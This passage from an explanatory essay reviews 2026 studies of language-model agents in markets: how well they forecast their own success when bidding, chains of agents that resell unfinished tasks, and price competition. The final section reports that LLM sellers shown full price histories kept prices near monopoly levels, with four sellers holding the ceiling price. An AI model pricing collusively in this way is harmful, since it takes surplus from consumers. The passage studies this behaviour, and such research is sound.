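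|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 92.9% | 80.6% | 1,801 | 55,969 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.6% | 14,774 | 35,820 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% | 77.4% | 18,333 | 53,085 |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 66.3% | 79.6% | 2,647 | 3,970 |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.2% | 80.6% | 2,909 | 25,036 |
| GPT-5-mini | 61.4% | 75.3% | 2,595 | 28,276 |

The models were about equally good at fixing bugs, but their estimates of their own success differed widely. Only the two Claude models forecast their results better than a baseline that used only their overall success rate. Every model underestimated its token use, by factors from 1.5 for GPT-5.2-pro to 31 for Gemini. If the factor had been the same for every model, the forecasts would still have ranked them correctly, but Gemini forecast the fewest tokens and used the most.

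Fradkin and Krishnan turned each forecast into a bid. A model that fails pays a penalty of $2, so the lowest payment at which it expects to break even is

bid = (token cost + 2 × (1 − p)) / p,

where p is its stated chance of success. A computer then drew a random price between $0 and $1 and gave the model the task at that price if its bid was lower. The model's bid does not affect what it gets paid, so it has no reason to bid anything else.

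In this formula, small differences in p change the bid substantially. If an attempt costs $0.10, the bid should be about $0.61 when p is 0.806, the actual success rate of both Gemini and GPT-5.2. Gemini's stated average of 0.929 gives a bid of $0.26, and GPT-5.2's 0.632 gives $1.32, which can never win. In the simulation, where forecasts varied from task to task, Gemini won 84.6 per cent of the auctions and GPT-5.2 won 5.4 per cent.

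Gemini also earned the most, $0.303 per task, compared with $0.391 for an ideal bidder that knew which of Gemini's attempts would succeed. GPT-5.2 earned $0.006 out of a possible $0.385. Overconfidence lost less money than underconfidence here because four in five attempts succeeded. A higher penalty or harder tasks would have reduced Gemini's earnings.

Giving the models a note of their past success rate and typical errors raised their average stated chance of success from 72.7 to 80.6 per cent, close to the actual 79.0. But average profit barely changed, going from $0.085 to $0.082 per task, because a model needs to know which tasks it will fail to bid well, and the note only described its overall record.

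Fradkin and Krishnan also ran a live market on 50 of the tasks, in which the six models bid for work and a different model could make a second attempt after a failure. The market solved 29 tasks, and GPT-5.2 working alone under the same conditions solved 24. In a follow-up, a setup in which a single model read the tasks and assigned them directly solved 27, and a rerun of the market solved 23. The market's advantage over GPT-5.2 therefore probably came from having six different models available rather than from prices. The two market runs differed by six tasks under the same rules, so the experiment is too small to rank these methods with any confidence.

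In these markets, each task goes to one model, and no model buys an input from another. Producers in a task dependency network do buy inputs from one another, and they are assumed to know their own costs and always deliver. MarketBench shows how demanding that assumption is for AI agents, but it does not test how a mistaken bid affects the rest of a chain. All six models now have successors, so the figures reflect early 2026.

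### Selling an unfinished task to the next agent

*Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) describes a chain of language-model agents. An agent buys a partly finished task, works on it, and auctions the result to the next agent. Whoever completes the task receives the reward. Since agents bid according to what they expect to earn later, the resale prices should pass the reward back to everyone who contributed.

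Language models predict their own success poorly, so Gemp and colleagues attach a small neural network to each model to bid for it. They train the network on the results of earlier auctions to learn what a task is worth to its agent and how far below that value to bid. In their main design the highest bidder pays its own bid, so bidding the full value would leave no profit. One training method lowers the bid, as a fraction of the value, after a win and raises it after a loss.

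The simplest test used artificial translators and offered a $1 reward for getting a text into the right language. Translating from French to Korean through Spanish and English cost $0.04 in total. With only one translator for each pair of languages, the market collapsed. A translator that has produced the Spanish text can sell it only to the one that translates Spanish into English. That buyer would earn about $0.88 from the text but can bid almost nothing, because nobody will outbid it. The seller can't recover its costs and goes bankrupt. The previous step then loses a buyer, and the failure spreads back through the network.

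The problem arises because each agent pays its costs before it knows its selling price, so its customer can ignore those costs. Complementary inputs are not the cause, since each agent buys one thing and sells one thing, and networks of that kind always have equilibrium prices. In SAMP-SB, all the auctions close together, so a picker with a cost of 3 never has to sell a lemon for less. Babaioff and Nisan had warned about running linked markets one after another, because a tyre maker that must buy rubber before selling tyres will bid cautiously for the rubber.

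Changing the auction rule did not solve the problem. If the sole buyer pays the second-highest bid, which is zero, and the seller receives the highest, the platform has to cover the $0.88, which is the VCG deficit again. If the seller also receives the second-highest bid, the market collapses as before.

Adding rivals worked better. Gemp and colleagues gave each step several translators whose costs differed by up to 50 per cent from a base cost. With two translators per step, the market recovered under two of the four training methods, and with four translators it recovered under all of them. They argue against making the rivals identical, because competition would then leave no profit and no reason to take part.

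The next experiments used real tasks. In a research task, agents with access to different document collections compete to add evidence before another agent writes the answer. Using a small model, the market answered 73.4 per cent of the questions correctly. The same model working alone answered 48.4 per cent correctly, and a much larger one 78.8 per cent at about ten times the market's cost. The market's score fell to 40.0 per cent with a different training method, so how the agents learn to bid matters a good deal. On mathematics problems, where agents bid to check or improve a solution, the market scored 74.8 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent for a single model that decided when to continue.

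The market's advantage nearly disappeared on questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs, where it scored 85.0 per cent and the small model alone scored 84.8. The market cost about eight times as much, mostly because an extra model rates at every step how useful each agent would be. Because this model rates the agents centrally, they do not rely on prices alone.

In terms of the one-unit model, this is a single good passing down a line, with a choice of agent at each step. No two agents can work at the same time, and no agent can buy two unfinished pieces and combine them, which rules out an assembler that needs both metalwork and a transmission. So the experiments support using prices for one-input chains with several rivals per step. They do not test agents that need several inputs, the case in which Walsh and Wellman's auctions had the most trouble.

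### Sellers that keep prices high

Having several rivals per step helps only if they compete. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied whether language models compete in *How language model agents reshape price competition*. In their main market, two sellers offer the same good, which costs each of them 0.10 per unit to supply. Buyers want 1,000 units per period, will pay up to 0.36 per unit, and all buy from the cheaper seller. If both sellers ask 0.30, each sells 500 units, but a seller that slightly undercuts the other sells all 1,000. In a single round, this incentive drives prices down to between 0.100 and 0.126 on the grid of prices they used.

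The round repeats hundreds or thousands of times, so a seller can also learn that undercutting starts a price war. Ordinary learning programs mostly did not learn this. When Bichler and colleagues paired seven of them in every combination, leaving out a method called UCB, 20 of the 21 markets ended at competitive prices.

For language models, the result depended on how the experimenters connected them to the market. In one set-up, a model saw the raw price history, including its rival's prices, and chose a new price every period. Two of these sellers kept prices so high that consumers received only 15 per cent of the available surplus, equivalent to an average price of about 0.32. In another set-up, the model saw a summary of its own results and, every 25 or 50 periods, chose a range of prices and a probability for each. Consumers then received 95 per cent of the surplus.

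In a second market, where the sellers' products differ slightly, sellers with the full history charged about as much as a monopolist would. Either hiding the rival's price or summarising the history was enough to roughly halve the excess over the competitive price. With every change combined, the excess fell to 13 per cent of the monopoly level. Asking for a range of prices instead of one price made no difference by itself. The wording of the instructions can't explain the difference between the competitive and high-price set-ups, because one of the competitive set-ups used the same profit-oriented instructions as the high-price one.

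More sellers did not reliably lower prices. In one run with four sellers that saw the full history, all four settled at the ceiling of 0.36 by period 74 and stayed there. A similar run with three sellers averaged 0.26 over its last 100 periods. These were single runs, so they show that high prices can persist with four sellers, but not how often.

Hiding prices does not reliably solve this problem. When a seller with the full history faced one that couldn't see its rival's prices, the average price still stayed near 0.26 late in the run, because the seller that couldn't see prices noticed that it could charge more and keep selling. A supply chain that relies on public prices to coordinate its agents also can't hide much. SAMP-SB sends every bidder a new quote after each offer, although the quote is one price for the whole market and does not list each rival's offer.

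Unlike one-unit agents, each of these sellers can serve the whole market, needs no inputs, and meets the same rivals repeatedly. Members of a supply chain formed once have little chance to punish undercutting. But a job shop may bid for similar work every week, and the three-shop metalwork network shows what could happen then. The competitive price is 1, the best chain uses two units of metalwork to make T1's transmission and the car, and the total surplus is 13. If all three shops learned to ask just under 11, T1 would become too expensive, T2 would make the transmission, and the shops would sell only one unit, for a combined gain of almost 10. If they took turns selling it, each would earn an average of more than 3 per car instead of nothing. The total surplus would fall to 10, and the prices would indicate a shortage of metalwork even though two of the three shops were idle.
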